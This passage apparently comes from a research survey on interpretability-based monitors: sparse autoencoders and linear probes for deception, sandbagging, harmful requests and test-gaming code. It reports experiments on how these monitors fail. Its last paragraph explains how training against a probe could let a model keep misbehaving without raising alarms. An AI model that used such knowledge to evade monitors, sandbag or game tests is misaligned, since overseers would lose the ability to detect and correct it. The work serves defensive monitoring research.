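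Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained only on the task's sentences did better than the general ones but still missed some information. In one part of the model, the activation contained both names, and removing either affected the answer about equally. Yet under every setting the researchers tried, the SAEs learned many latents for individual values of one name and few for the other. Makelov and colleagues suspect this happened because the second name's directions were slightly shorter. Even a dictionary trained on the right text can therefore miss an important signal if it occurs alongside a slightly stronger one.

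Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) revised the comparison in the published version and found that newer SAE designs were competitive with the supervised dictionary. The earlier gap therefore came partly from how people trained SAEs at the time. Both versions mainly measure how well a dictionary can edit the model's behavior, so they are only indirect evidence about detection.

The main drawback of a supervised dictionary is that it needs a list of attributes covering everything in the activation that matters for the task. Makelov and colleagues found that the choice of attributes was crucial. Three attributes were enough for sentences with two names, but nobody has such a list for sabotage.

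*AlignSAE* (2025) reduces this burden by reserving a few latents for concepts that developers have named and labelled, and leaving the others free. In a test with six concepts, the raw activations formed overlapping clusters, while the six reserved latents separated the concepts completely. Six direct probes might have done the same, since the reserved latents were also trained with labels. *Position* distinguishes SAEs from concept bottleneck models, whose concepts people specify before training. The reserved latents resemble such a bottleneck, so only the free latents could represent a concept that nobody thought of.

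### Choosing which directions a probe may use

Developers can also leave the dictionary unchanged and use its descriptions to choose which directions a probe may use. Yoo and Skapars did this for deception, using principal components instead of latents. For each component, GPT-5-mini read the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring examples, then rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. The highest rating given was 6, and the probe used 19 components that received it in both of two runs. As described earlier, this probe improved greatly on the harder insider-trading set but only slightly on sandbagging.

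After Yoo and Skapars removed ambiguous answers, they had only 231 training examples, 59 of them honest. With so few examples, a probe limited to 19 directions might generalize better simply because it has fewer weights to estimate. But a probe limited to the 19 components with the most variance did much worse on both of these sets, so the choice of directions also mattered.

The ratings were sensible but fallible. One top-rated component contrasted denial and deflection with giving details. Another, which contrasted talk of illness and leave with talk of projects, was rated 3. Yet when Yoo and Skapars searched for the best components using labelled target data, they found that the illness component was selected for both the insider-trading set and sandbagging. Either it was useful for a reason its extreme examples did not show, or the search picked it by chance.

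Yoo and Skapars did not remove components from the running model to check their descriptions. In the closest test with latents, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model prune eight latents by their descriptions. This was less successful, with only small gains on changed inputs. But they started from the latents that best separated the training data, which may have left few good ones to choose from, while Yoo and Skapars considered 100 components regardless of their link to the labels.

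### Repairing the labelled data

The best-supported combination uses the dictionary only during development. Developers rank the latents by how much their activations differ between the dangerous and harmless examples, then read what the top ones respond to. If a latent has nothing to do with the danger, they look for the difference between the two classes that activates it. They fix the data, for example by giving both classes the same format, and train a direct probe on the repaired data. The finished monitor does not contain a dictionary, so it loses no information to reconstruction.

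In this way, Smith and colleagues found a flaw in an early version of their data on harmful requests. One of the latents that best separated the classes responded to question marks. The harmless set contained questions, but every harmful example was an instruction. The classes also differed in other formatting, such as prompts that ended in a bracket. The researchers standardized the format and trained their nearly perfect direct probe on the cleaned data. They are not sure they would have noticed the question marks using only direct probes.

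Developers can take the latents from a different model than the one they will monitor, because the flaw is in the text. They can look for the flaw with a small open model that already has a published dictionary, then train the probe on a larger model that has none.

Anthropic's academic-formatting latent shows why a test set may not reveal such a flaw. The latent was active on 10% to 15% of the texts, mostly harmless ones, in three of the synthetic data sets. When Bricken and colleagues removed it and retrained the classifier, performance fell on most of the synthetic test sets and stayed about the same on the human-written one. The synthetic test sets shared the flaw, so the classifier scored higher on them when it used the latent.

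Bricken and colleagues also looked for weaknesses without using the dictionary. They took the entries of the raw activation with the largest weights in the direct probe and read the texts on which these entries were highest. Based on these texts, they added polite endings such as "Thanks so much for your help!" to harmful requests. Few of these requests passed as harmless, while nearly all of those with academic endings did. But this was a weak alternative to the dictionary, because single entries of an activation rarely mean anything.

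Kantamneni and colleagues tested a stronger baseline, which is to read the texts that score highest on the whole direct probe. In their data set of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a single dictionary latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. The latent responded mainly to periods and other punctuation, and the AI texts more often ended in a period while the human texts more often ended in a space. The researchers then ran a direct probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, and its highest scores were also on punctuation. Reading those results could therefore have revealed the flaw in the data set without a dictionary.

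Their second example involved wrong labels. In a well-known data set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, they noticed that a latent for bad grammar was active on many sentences labelled grammatical, most of which were ungrammatical. A direct probe pointed to the same problem. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000.

On the sentences with disputed labels, the single latent agreed with the vote more often than the direct probe did. This is weak evidence for the dictionary, because a detector agrees with the vote on these sentences only when it contradicts the original label, which gives an advantage to any detector that fits the original labels poorly. The two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse on those with undisputed labels.

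A dictionary still has the practical advantage of separating cues into latents. A direct probe combines all its cues into one score, and the strongest cue can dominate the highest-scoring texts. Many latents also have published descriptions, but these need checking. The latent that best recognized places in Italy, with an AUC of 0.989, was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". A developer who trusted that description might have treated a sound latent as evidence of a flaw.

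None of these studies measured how much the repairs improved a direct probe on unfamiliar data. Smith and colleagues only presume that their probe would have learned the formatting differences and generalized worse.

### Does the model use what the probe reads?

A direct probe can detect a lie using parts of the activation that have no effect on what the model says. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, investigated this by splitting a probe's score into contributions from latents:

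w·x = w·b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) (w·dᵢ) + w·(x − x̂)

Each latent contributes its activity times its alignment with the probe. The last term is the part of the score that comes from the reconstruction error.

Tiwari and colleagues used a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B, which was told to judge factual statements deceptively by answering "True" or "False". The probe separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. They ranked 16,384 latents by their alignment with the probe, |w·dᵢ|, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to a small change in each latent's activity. The two top-100 lists shared 12 latents, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

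They then removed different parts of the activation and counted how many answers changed:

| Removed from the activation | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 latents that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| 16 latents high on both lists | 12.1% |
| 16 latents best aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 latents to which the answer is most sensitive | 5.4% |
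| 16 random latents | 0.8% |

The probe's direction clearly affects the model's answers. The latents best aligned with it have a weak effect, in large part because the ranking ignores how active they are. Selecting latents with activity taken into account nearly tripled the effect, even though the selection used no information about the model's answers.

The latents that rank high on both lists are better evidence that the probe and the model rely on different things. Removing them changed twice as many answers as removing the best-aligned latents, but moved the probe's score less than a third as much. Removing them did not make the model honest, since nearly all the changed answers went from "True" to "False" and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

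This method works only if the dictionary preserves the probe's signal. One probe was trained to detect code written to pass visible tests without solving the problem. When a dictionary for Qwen3-8B reconstructed the activations, only 26% of the margin in the probe's score remained. Removing 50 latents changed a third of the probe's classifications on the reconstruction but only 2% on the real activations, so a list of those latents would have been a misleading explanation of the probe.

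A monitor that only raises alarms does not need features that drive behavior. If a user asks for help with a weapon, the danger is in the request, and a feature that the model computes but never uses can still identify it. Whether a feature drives behavior matters if developers want to stop a lie by editing the activation, or if they cite an alarm as evidence of why the model acted as it did. It also matters if they penalize the model during training for setting off the monitor, because the model could then lose the features that only the probe reads and keep misbehaving without triggering an alarm.
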